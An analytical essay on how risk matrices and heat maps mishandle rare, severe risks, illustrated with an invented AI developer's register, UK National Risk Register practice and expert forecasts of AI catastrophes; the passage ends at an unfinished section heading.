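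More rows might help people who can estimate probabilities well, despite Curtis and Carey's warning about ten-point scales. Research cited by Wintle and colleagues suggests that forecasters of geopolitical events can accurately distinguish nine to twelve numerical categories. People asked to supply words for probabilities usually produce five or six. A five-row grid may therefore lose some of a good forecaster's precision, though skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to events with probabilities far below 1%.

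### Reading the finished grid

Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomized experiments on whether people understand a matrix that someone else has filled in. The 2,699 participants across both experiments came from the UK public and matched the population by age and sex. The risks were hypothetical floods called A and B, and the likelihood bands came from the UK's National Risk Register.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw the floods in one of four formats: a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. People who saw the standard grid averaged 6.8 out of 8 on simple questions, such as which flood was more likely. They averaged only 7.6 out of 18 on questions that involved comparing changes, such as which of two floods' likelihood a local council had reduced more. People who had only the paragraph averaged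 7.2 on these harder questions, a difference small enough to be chance. The grid with growing cells was the only one to score reliably higher than the text, and it averaged just 7.75.

The rows of a standard grid all have the same height, which may explain why people have difficulty reading it. Moving a flood from the 5–25% band to the 1–5% band lowers its probability by far more percentage points than moving it from 1–5% to 0.2–1%, but both moves shift it by one cell.

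The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested different labels. Some participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times greater than the one below. The larger numbers raised the average comparison score from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18. Participants could use the labels to answer the questions that asked how many times more likely one flood was than the other, but the gain remained when the researchers dropped those questions.

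Those two averages include people who saw text as well as people who saw a grid. Among readers of a standard grid with a separate key, the new labels raised the score from 7.60 to 10.32. Text readers with the same labels and key did at least as well, averaging 10.91, so the numbers helped far more than the grid did. On a broader score out of 24 that included the simple questions, however, standard-grid readers beat text readers by about one point. Even with the better labels, participants got more than two in five of the comparisons wrong.

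This is awkward for logarithmic scoring, because exponents go up in equal steps, much like the labels from 1 to 5. Risk D's score of 8 looks only slightly higher than the copyright settlement's 7, although D's expected loss is about 28 times as large. Scientists can have trouble with such scales too. In a survey of professional ecologists that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes and 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. A company that calculates with exponents would do better to print the full amounts on the chart, although Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that a label such as 625 can make a rough guess look precise.

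These experiments differed greatly from how a board uses a matrix. Each chart showed one or two floods, whereas a company's heat map may show 25 risks, and crowding could make a grid either more useful or more confusing. Most participants had never used a matrix. In the second experiment, the minority who had used one did comparatively well with the standard grid, so experience may reduce the difficulty. The experiments compared matrices with a paragraph that gave the same categories in words, not with a full quantitative analysis, so they don't show whether a board would decide better with a loss distribution.

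The grids showing the floods were designed to test labels and cell shapes, but most companies also colour their cells. A leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu from the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication in Cambridge, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, summarizes studies of how the colours affect people's choices. People favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices, were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is evidence of the bias's direction but not its strength.

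On the developer's grid, the bias would lead a director who wants fewer red cells to reduce the risk of the copyright settlement rather than risk D. Lowering the settlement's probability from 30% to 19% would turn it from red to amber and reduce expected loss by $33 million a year. Cutting D's probability tenfold, to 0.05%, would reduce expected loss by $2.25 billion but leave D in the same amber cell.

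Sutherland and Protopopescu advise against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. Many boards would find that hard to accept, because they use the colours to decide what to discuss. The growing cells have had more success. The UK government used them in its 2020 National Risk Register.

### Numbers from poor judges

Most of these findings support using numbers rather than words, but a precise number can still be wrong. A person is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), a review of research on how people express uncertainty, reports that intuitive probabilities are poorly calibrated and that people are overconfident in them.

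Such estimates can also contradict one another. The probabilities of the separate ways something can happen should add up to its overall probability, and two events together can never be more likely than either one alone, but people neglect both rules. If the developer asked its staff for the chances of catastrophic misuse by thieves, customers and insiders, and counted each incident under only one heading, the three answers might add up to more than the same staff's estimate for risk D as a whole. The company could then get a different rating for D by splitting the question.

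The uncertainty matters most where the probability is smallest. If the true figure for risk D could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, its expected loss could be from $250 million to $25 billion a year. Writing "0.5%" in the register avoids confusion over the word "rare" but doesn't narrow that range.

People can at least check a numerical estimate. If the company gives the service outage a 60% chance each year, a decade of records will show whether that was roughly right, and its staff can adjust. If an estimate of 0.5% is correct, the catastrophe happens once every 200 years on average, which is too rare for a decade of records to show whether the estimate was roughly right. Staff can become better calibrated by practising on questions with known answers, but they have no set of past catastrophes like risk D to practise on.

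## What the top severity category hides

The top band of the impact axis is open-ended, so the smallest loss that qualifies and the worst possible loss get the same label. Good probability estimates would not fix this. Organizations also set very different thresholds for the band.

### Where the top band begins

The US Naval Safety Command's most serious accident class, Class A, starts at one death, one permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or $2.5 million of damage. The top category in the Department of Defense standard also starts at one death, but its financial threshold is $10 million. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the top band starts above 1,000 deaths or at costs in the tens of billions of pounds.

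Floors for AI risks can be far higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about catastrophes that kill more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. They contrast this floor with the one in an earlier forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues, where a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths. The table compares each floor with the death of everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

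| Scale | Deaths at the floor | Orders of magnitude from the floor to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Safety Command, Class A | 1 | 9.9 |
| Department of Defense, "catastrophic" | 1 | 9.9 |
| UK government, level 5 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | 3.9 |
| Karger and colleagues' tournament | 800 million | 1.0 |

The top band of the UK scale covers a far wider range of deaths than the lower ones. The lower bands run from 1 to 8 deaths, 9 to 40, 41 to 200 and 201 to 1,000, so each upper limit is about five times the one before. At that rate, it would take seven more bands to get from 1,000 deaths to the whole UK population of about 69 million, but the register has only one. In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office described a pandemic with up to 840,000 deaths, which would be a 9 if the bands continued but is a 5 because the scale ends there.

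The 2026 edition seems to use the same scale, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same limits for a "moderate" impact as the 2025 table. According to the BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a pandemic and a failure of the water supply are now both rated as having a catastrophic impact and a high likelihood. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says analysts raised the water risk to level 5 after finding much larger effects on essential services. A long water outage would be a national emergency but would probably not kill hundreds of thousands of people, yet it now shares a cell with a pandemic.

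The UK government assesses AI separately from the emergencies on this grid because it classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes security or the economy. The officials responsible for each emergency must still show how AI could make it worse.

### The average loss above the floor

The minimum loss for the top category does not determine the average loss within it. Suppose losses in the category follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses with rare but enormous extremes. If the category starts at a loss of u, the chance that a loss in it exceeds a larger amount x is (u/x)^a. The exponent a controls how quickly large losses become rare. Doubling the loss cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter when a is 2, but only to a half when a is 1.

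The average loss is the floor plus the area under that curve from u upwards. For a greater than 1, the area is u/(a − 1), so the average is u + u/(a − 1), or a·u/(a − 1). For a of 1 or less, the area is infinite, and so is the average. The invented AI developer's top band starts at $1 billion, which gives these results:

| Exponent a | Median loss | Average loss | Chance of a loss over $1 trillion |
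|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $2 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | $11 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | $2 billion | infinite | 1 in 1,000 |

The medians are close together, so a company that had suffered two or three such losses could not tell from those losses which row described its risk. But if each kind of loss had a 0.5% annual chance of happening, the expected annual loss would be $10 million in the first row, $55 million in the second and infinite in the third. All three would have the same ratings as risk D, the catastrophic misuse of a model. Range compression has no limit in an open band, unlike in a closed band, where the limit can be calculated from the band's edges.

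A catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive, so the average death toll must be finite. If every catastrophe kills at least one million people and any result above 8.3 billion counts as 8.3 billion, the average is 2 million deaths for an exponent of 2, about 7 million for 1.1, 10 million for 1 and 181 million for 0.5. These averages still differ by a factor of 90, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the exponent.

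### What 272 experts put in the top band

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts to find out how much probability they would place in such a band. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed the three rounds held between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 types of AI risk, and each person rated severity only for the types they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

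For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With pragmatic safeguards, both probabilities fell to about 12%, but the probability for each of the 24 risks was still at least 5%.

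These estimates are very high, and there are reasons to discount them. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists with no record as forecasters, some had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. Forecasts for 2030 in Karger's tournament were only between 0.01% and 0.35%. But much of that difference could come from the minimum death toll each group was asked about. If death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, a 21.5% chance of more than a million deaths implies a 0.03% chance of more than 800 million, which is within the tournament's range. The comparison is rough because the Delphi category also included financial and political catastrophes, but it shows that two groups can appear to disagree greatly when they have mainly been asked about different things.

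The study also gave each risk an average severity from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both averaged 3.49, although the first had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. False information averaged 3.44, only slightly lower, with a 12.8% chance. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so some of these differences may be noise, but the average would hide real ones too. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises the average by only 0.1, whether the catastrophe kills a million people or everyone.

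Saeri and colleagues first set the floor for financial catastrophe at $10 billion, but a pilot test showed that this was too low because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised the floor to $100 billion but left the "severe" band ending at $10 billion, and they admit that a $50 billion loss now belongs to neither level. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, so the count of 18 depends partly on where they drew the bands.

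### Whose loss the scale measures

The same experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. Users of AI and other affected people mostly got a 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers typically got a 3 or 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got a 2. Yet the experts considered developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, the most responsible for preventing harm.

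A company's matrix often measures impact as harm to the company, so the losses it counts can't exceed what the company has to lose. If the invented developer is worth $50 billion, risk D can cost its owners at most $50 billion, and the other $450 billion of the $500 billion loss falls on other people. With a probability of 0.5% a year, D's expected annual loss is $250 million for the company and $2.5 billion in total.

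The difference affects which safeguards look worthwhile. A safeguard that halves D's probability saves society $1.25 billion a year on average but saves the company only $125 million. If it costs $500 million a year, a company that counts only its own losses will not buy it. Another safeguard might reduce the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion without changing the probability. That would be worth $2 billion a year to society and nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt in either case.

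The board could not detect this from the heat map, because D gets the same rating either way, so nobody has to decide whose loss the register covers. Liability law alone does not close the gap, since a court cannot collect more than the company and its insurers can pay. Compulsory insurance, one of the measures Saeri and colleagues list, would help up to the policy's limit.

Governments draw a similar boundary. When the UK government scores a risk, it focuses mainly on harm within the UK, even if the event happens abroad. Its 2025 register gives "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" an impact of 4, one level below a pandemic. That rating may be sensible for British emergency planners, but it would be a poor guide to how many people might die around the world. A developer whose models are used worldwide has less justification for counting only its own financial losses.

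### Extending or splitting the scale

Adding more bands at the top helps only if the developer also stops multiplying the ratings and uses logarithmic scores. If it continued its tenfold bands but kept multiplying, $1–10 billion would be a 5, $10–100 billion a 6 and $100 billion–1 trillion a 7. Risk D would then score 1 × 7 = 7 and still rank last, behind the data breach at 9 and the outage at 10.

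The last band would also still be open. With a Pareto exponent of 2, only 0.1% of the expected loss comes from losses more than 1,000 times the original floor, so three extra tenfold bands would cover nearly all of it. With an exponent of 1.1, which means a heavier tail, half of the expected loss comes from beyond those three bands, so adding bands works less well for the risks that need it more.

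A scale for deaths can avoid this problem because it has a natural end. Ten tenfold bands cover the range from one death to ten billion. Assessors would have little basis for choosing between 10 million and 100 million deaths, but they could spread their probability over several bands, as the Delphi experts did.

Separate scales for deaths and money would also make explicit the dollar value per death that combined scales imply. Either one death or a $10 million loss is enough for the Department of Defense's top category. The Delphi scale sets the threshold for its top category at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. A risk that killed 900,000 people would be "severe" on that scale, while one that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be "catastrophic". At the $10 million per life assumed for risk D, those 900,000 deaths would be a loss of $9 trillion.

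Saeri and colleagues recognize that their categories may not match across scales, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If the scales are kept separate, no one has to decide how much of one harm equals another until the risk must be put in a single cell. The UK government now bases the overall rating on the most severe of seven kinds of impact. This avoids averaging a high death toll with a small environmental effect, but a risk that is catastrophic in all seven ways can score no higher than a risk that is catastrophic in one.

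The third repair is a separate class for irreversible outcomes, which existing scales group with lesser harms. The military standard puts irreversible environmental damage in the same category as a single death, and the Delphi scale puts a threat to humanity's existence at the same level as a little over a million deaths. A society can rebuild after a million deaths but perhaps not after an event that threatens humanity's existence, and expected loss may not be able to represent that difference.

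Such a class would need a stricter test than irreversibility, because every death is irreversible. "Society could not recover" is a better test, though people will disagree about which events meet it. The class would also need a minimum probability, or nearly any activity could qualify through a far-fetched chain of events. Both are policy choices that a board would have to make openly. Of the three repairs, this one helps most with risk D, because decisions about the worst outcomes would no longer depend on the score.

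### The same response for everything in the band

The size of the open band doesn't matter for a yes-or-no choice if everything in the band gets the same maximum response. If the developer will not release a model that could plausibly kill a million people, it doesn't need to know whether the number might be a billion. Estimating the number would waste time and might start an argument that delays the decision.

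In most matrices, however, the response depends on likelihood as well as severity. The military standard, for example, rates improbable catastrophes Medium. It may be reasonable to accept a one-in-a-million chance of one death but not the same chance of a million deaths, and a program manager can't apply that distinction if both risks have the same code.

A government also has to be able to afford the maximum response for every risk that qualifies. If a 10% chance of catastrophe were the trigger, 18 of the 24 AI risks in the Delphi results would qualify at once, and a government with a limited budget would have to rank them by some other means. Raising the top category's minimum severity would shorten the list by leaving out disasters that still deserve serious attention. Lowering it to a single death, as the military scales do, would require the same response to a fatal accident on a test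 range and to human extinction, which would be excessive for the accident or inadequate for extinction.

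## Rating the likelihood of events that have never happened

Even a separate class for irreversible disasters needs a minimum probability, so someone still has to estimate the chance of an event with no precedent. Many likelihood scales make this awkward because they use frequencies, such as "once in ten years", which come from counting past cases. The hypothetical AI developer has no past cases of risk D, the catastrophic misuse of a model.

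### Two meanings of probability

Probability can mean a frequency. When an engineer says that a type of server has a 10% chance of failing in a year, she usually means that about a tenth of a large group of similar servers fail each year. Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something given what she knows. She can measure it by comparing bets. If she is equally willing to bet on catastrophic misuse next year and on drawing the only black ball from a bag of 200, her degree of belief is 0.5%. She can arrive at that number without repeated trials, but she may have very little evidence for it.

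Frequencies suit the service outage because each year of running the servers is another trial of roughly the same thing. They suit risk D badly, and only partly because it has never happened. People who want to misuse a model adapt to the company's defences, so a count of last year's attempts reflects defences that may no longer exist. Next year's model may also be able to help with a weapon that this year's could not, and ten years without an incident on weaker models would be little evidence about that risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the lack of relevant historical data also makes it harder to estimate the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

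### What an event-free record can prove

Suppose, generously, that every year is a similar and independent trial. If an event occurs at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

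Ten event-free years give an upper bound of 0.3 events a year, which is an annual probability of about 26%. Four of the developer's five likelihood ratings are compatible with that record. To support the 0.5% estimate for risk D, the company would need 3/0.005 = 600 event-free years. Sixty similar companies could collect 600 company-years in a decade, but few companies develop advanced models, and their products change too fast for one year's record to represent another's. If only the most recent year is relevant, the upper bound on the annual probability is 95%.

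The rule of three gives only an upper limit on an event's probability, so a different method is needed to get an estimate for the risk register. An old rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the probability of an event in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n trials. If each year is a trial, ten years without a catastrophe give a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, for the next year. Risk D would then have a likelihood rating of 3, a score of 15 and a red cell, with an expected loss of about $42 billion a year.

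The figure is so high because of the rule's prior, which is what it assumes before there are any data. Laplace's rule treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, so its estimate starts at 50%. Hardly anyone believes that a new AI company has a 50% chance of causing 50,000 deaths in its first year. The table compares this prior with two others. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight near 0 and 100%. The other starts at 0.5% and carries as much weight as 200 years of data.

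| Prior | Before any data | After 10 event-free years | Score for risk D after 10 years | After 100 event-free years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 8.3% | 15 (red) | 0.98% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 4.5% | 10 (amber) | 0.50% |
| Starts at 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.48% | 5 (amber) | 0.33% |

After ten years the highest estimate is 17 times the lowest, and the choice of prior determines the colour of the cell. The company has to justify that choice with evidence beyond its safety record, such as tests of what its models can do or the history of comparable technologies.

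### When the argument may be wrong

Experts who have no record to count can still calculate a probability from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

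Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001, plus about one in a billion), roughly 10,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the original calculation would barely change it.

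An error rate of 1% is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though patients' lives depend on the calculations. Experts also make mistakes in their theories and models. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

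One of their cases concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Some people feared it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. A safety analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

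The analysis relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. This argument has a gap, because observers always find that their own planet survived, even if most planets like it did not. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flawed argument had not hidden a large danger. The same gap affects any claim that humanity's long survival shows extinction to be unlikely. The gap matters much less for risk D, because plenty of people would survive to record the event.

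Physicists have sometimes claimed far more certainty than this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculation may produce such a number, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify treating it as the probability of disaster.

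Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty might lower an ordinary probability estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. A harder problem is that their formula requires an explicit probability of catastrophe if the argument fails but provides no way to estimate it, and they admit that this probability is largely unknown. Someone who puts it at one in a billion, because nothing else suggests any danger, gets a total of one in a billion again.

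The formula makes little difference to risk D's 0.5%. If that estimate had a 1% chance of being wrong and the true figure were then 10%, the total would rise only to about 0.6%. The formula matters more when the developer claims that a new safeguard has nearly eliminated the risk. If the developer says the safeguard lowers D's probability to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it does not work at all, the probability is about one in 20,000. The expected loss is then about $25 million a year instead of $500,000, but the heat map would be the same for both.

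A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a theory against smaller, more common accidents. The developer could check whether its model of misuse correctly predicts the number of minor incidents, though a model that gets those right may still be wrong about the largest incidents.

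### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government has to turn estimates like these into ratings for dozens of national emergencies. Its 2015 *National risk register of civil emergencies chapter 3 methodology* describes how officials assessed attacks "more subjectively" than accidents and natural hazards, by weighing attackers' willingness against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Officials plotted the two groups on separate matrices and warned that the scales were not directly comparable. The 2026 edition of the register plots all the risks on one matrix.

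The UK government estimates the chance of a non-malicious risk over five years and a malicious one over two, because malicious threats change more quickly. The different timescales make the risks harder to compare. A flood with a 3% chance over five years and a cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years both get a likelihood rating of 3, but the flood has about a 0.6% chance each year and the cyberattack about 1.5%.

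The lowest row covers likelihoods below 0.2%. For a non-malicious risk, that means less than about one in 2,500 a year. Under the rule of three, it would take 7,500 years without an event to support a rate that low, so officials cannot rely on the historical record alone. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to reach a percentage, which they convert into a score from 1 to 5.

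Each percentage applies to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. This keeps plans affordable, but it removes some of the rarest catastrophes before anyone rates their likelihood. The choice of scenario also affects the rating, since a milder version of the same hazard is usually more likely.

COVID-19 showed the danger of rating the wrong scenario. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on the UK's risk planning, describes a 2017 risk register that rated the likelihood of both pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases at 4 out of 5. The influenza scenario involved 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, while the scenario for new diseases, including coronaviruses, involved "up to 100 fatalities". By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19. The likelihood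 rating for a new disease was reasonable, but it was for an outbreak less than a thousandth as deadly as COVID-19. Officials could imagine a larger outbreak, since they had held an exercise about the coronavirus MERS in 2016, but a witness told the committee that senior policymakers reacted with "incredulity" to warnings of a disease killing millions.

The committee concluded that the government's method was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and could create false confidence. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one of its members complained that officials had rarely thought beyond two years. The government agreed with the spirit of the report and accepted many of its recommendations.

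In 2023 the Cabinet Office lengthened the period for non-malicious risks from two years to five. This captures more rare events, partly because any event is more likely to happen over a longer period. A risk of 0.05% a year has a 0.1% chance over two years and a 0.25% chance over five, so it moves up a row although the danger is the same. In 2025 officials began updating individual risks whenever they had better evidence, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition includes a planning scenario for "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, and gives it a 5–25% chance over five years.

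Planning for any pathogen is probably the most useful of these changes, because a broader category has a longer record. Pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, though they differed greatly in severity. AI has no comparable record. The government classes it as a chronic risk, which has no single event to count. Assessors should therefore describe how much such a risk might increase or decrease over a set period, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

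### How far forecasters disagree about AI

The main evidence on the likelihood of AI catastrophes is people's beliefs, which differ widely. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by Karger and colleagues, brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2.1%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

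Saeri and colleagues' panel gave much higher figures in late 2025. The table converts both sets of forecasts to an annual probability, assuming for simplicity that the chance is the same every year.

| Forecasters | Catastrophe | Forecast | Chance per year | Likelihood rating on the developer's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri's panel, no new safeguards | AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, over 1 million deaths or similar harm | 21% in 5 years | 4.6% | 2 |
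| Saeri's panel, pragmatic safeguards | The same | 12% in 5 years | 2.5% | 2 |
| Tournament, AI specialists | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 12% by 2100 | 0.16% | 1 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | The same | 2.1% by 2100 | 0.03% | 1 |

The highest annual figure is more than 150 times the lowest. Much of that gap may again come from the different minimum death tolls. The first two rows are also averages, which a few very worried experts could have raised, while the others are medians. The last two rows share a definition but still differ by a factor of about six. Both groups would choose the bottom row of the developer's grid, so the grid would not show their disagreement.

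The company cannot easily tell which group to believe. The superforecasters earned their reputations on events that happen often enough to check. The specialists know more about AI, but most have no forecasting record. The company could score both groups on shorter-term questions, such as how many serious misuse incidents will occur next year. That would test their understanding of AI misuse, though not their judgement of its most extreme form.

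### A number and the knowledge behind it

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, has long argued that a probability alone describes risk poorly, because two people can both say 0.5% when one has decades of data and the other is guessing. He proposes showing the strength of the supporting knowledge beside each probability. That knowledge is weak if the estimate depends on crude assumptions, reliable data are missing, experts disagree or nobody understands the process well. Knowledge about risk D would be weak on all four counts, while knowledge about the service outage would be strong on most of them.

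The opposing view is that people can always state a degree of belief, and should, because they have to act anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment that discusses AI, argues that rough, contested probabilities from experts are common in risk management, and that there is no alternative to them when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is itself an option. A developer that declines to estimate D's probability still has to decide whether to release its model. If it releases the model, it has treated the risk as small enough to accept without giving anyone an estimate.

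This view seems right for a single decision that cannot wait, because a guess of 0.5% and a well-supported 0.5% give the same expected loss this year. But new evidence would change the guess more. Suppose the guess has the weight of 200 years of data, as in the last row of the table of priors, and the well-supported estimate has the weight of 20,000. One catastrophe in the next year would double the guess to about 1%, but raise the other estimate only to 0.505%. A board can therefore use strength of knowledge to judge how far an estimate may move and whether more research is worth paying for before a release.

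Aven's ratings of "weak", "medium" and "strong" are another ordinal scale, and the people who estimated the probability usually assign them too. A manager could use a weak rating to justify ignoring the risk, or a campaigner could use it to justify banning the activity. Ziosi and colleagues warn about the opposite problem, in which a precise score hides uncertainty and people then use it to compare unlike risks or allocate money.

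The rating is more useful if the company decides in advance what to do when knowledge is weak, such as getting an independent assessment or basing the decision on the upper end of the plausible range. It can also choose protections that do not depend on predicting one scenario. The House of Lords committee recommended this approach to the UK government, urging it to build general resilience instead of trying to forecast each emergency separately. For risk D, the developer could write "0.5% a year, plausible range 0.05% to 5%, weak knowledge". An entry of that length fits in a risk register but not in a cell of most heat maps.

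## Risks that share causes and add up

A risk register lists each risk in its own row, and a heat map plots each row as a separate point. Neither shows whether the risks tend to happen together. Suppose the invented AI developer has 50 risks on its register, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $100 million loss. If figures on the border between two bands go in the upper band, each risk gets a 2 for likelihood and a 4 for impact, so all 50 score 8 and are amber. Their combined expected loss is 50 × 1% × $100 million = $50 million a year, whether or not they are related.

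Suppose a company faces 50 risks, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $100 million loss. The heat map is the same whether or not these risks are related, but the chance of a disastrous year is very different. If the risks are independent, so that one happening doesn't change the probability of the others, the company has at least one loss in about 40% of years, but it loses $500 million or more in only 0.015% of years, or about one in 7,000. If a single event triggers all 50, the company loses nothing in 99% of years and $5 billion in the other 1%.

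### How risks in separate rows combine

Small risks add up even when they share no cause. A 0.9% chance of losing $900 million is green on the developer's matrix. Twelve such risks have a combined expected loss of $97 million a year, more than the $90 million expected from the copyright settlement, which is rated red. A company that automatically accepts green risks would still accept all twelve. Clemens (2000), a safety engineer, warns that analysts and managers can conclude that a whole system is acceptable because each hazard in it is. Safety codes encourage this by prescribing countermeasures one hazard at a time. Counting the listed risks doesn't help much, since a long list may only mean that the analyst was thorough.

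Clemens describes two hazards as independent if neither can cause the other, which overlooks common causes. Two data centres beside the same river do not cause each other's failures, but one flood can close both. A risk register may list each data centre separately, because each has its own manager, but omit the flood.

In a cascade, one loss makes another more likely. Thieves who breach the developer's systems might steal a model and misuse it. If 2% of data breaches led to risk D, the catastrophic misuse of a model, a 15% chance of a breach would account for 0.3 percentage points of D's 0.5% probability. Breaches would then account for $1.5 billion of D's expected loss, although the breach row shows only $9 million. Halving the chance of a breach would reduce the total expected loss by about $755 million a year, but the breach row would show only $4.5 million of that reduction.

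Several rows can also depend on the same safeguard. Suppose a monitoring system reduces the chance of each of the 50 risks from 20% a year to 1%. If the system misses a few incidents at random, the risks can still be independent. But the system could instead prevent every incident in most years and have a 5% chance of failing completely for a year, which would also give each risk a 1% chance (5% × 20%). The company would expect ten losses in a year when the system failed. Although every row would still show 1%, the company's overall chance of losing $500 million or more would be 4.9% a year, over 300 times the figure for independent risks.

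### Splitting and merging rows

The colours also depend on how the company divides its risks into rows. The copyright settlement, a 30% chance of losing $300 million, is red. The company could replace it with separate rows for authors, news publishers and musicians, each with a 10% chance of winning $300 million, assuming only one group can win. Each row would score 3 × 4 = 12, which is amber. The company could instead list four claims of $75 million that it would win or lose together, and each would also be amber, at 4 × 3 = 12. Either change would remove the register's only red cell and leave the expected loss at $90 million.

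In an example from Clemens, an analyst may have to rate the loss of a front wheel at highway speed as an unacceptable risk because it can kill the driver. If the analyst instead lists the failure of each wheel stud separately, every failure looks minor because the other studs can take the load. Clemens calls this an opportunity for "artful deceit", made easier because the longer list looks more thorough. Organizations can also split a risk this way unintentionally when each department keeps its own register.

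Merging rows does not reliably fix the problem. If the company combined its 50 independent risks into one row, that row would have about a 40% chance of a loss, usually of $100 million or $200 million, and would score 4 × 4 = 16. If one event triggered all 50, the combined row would have a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss and score 2 × 5 = 10. The merged row would therefore be red when a $5 billion loss is practically impossible and amber when it has a 1% chance.

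### Choosing safeguards with correlated benefits

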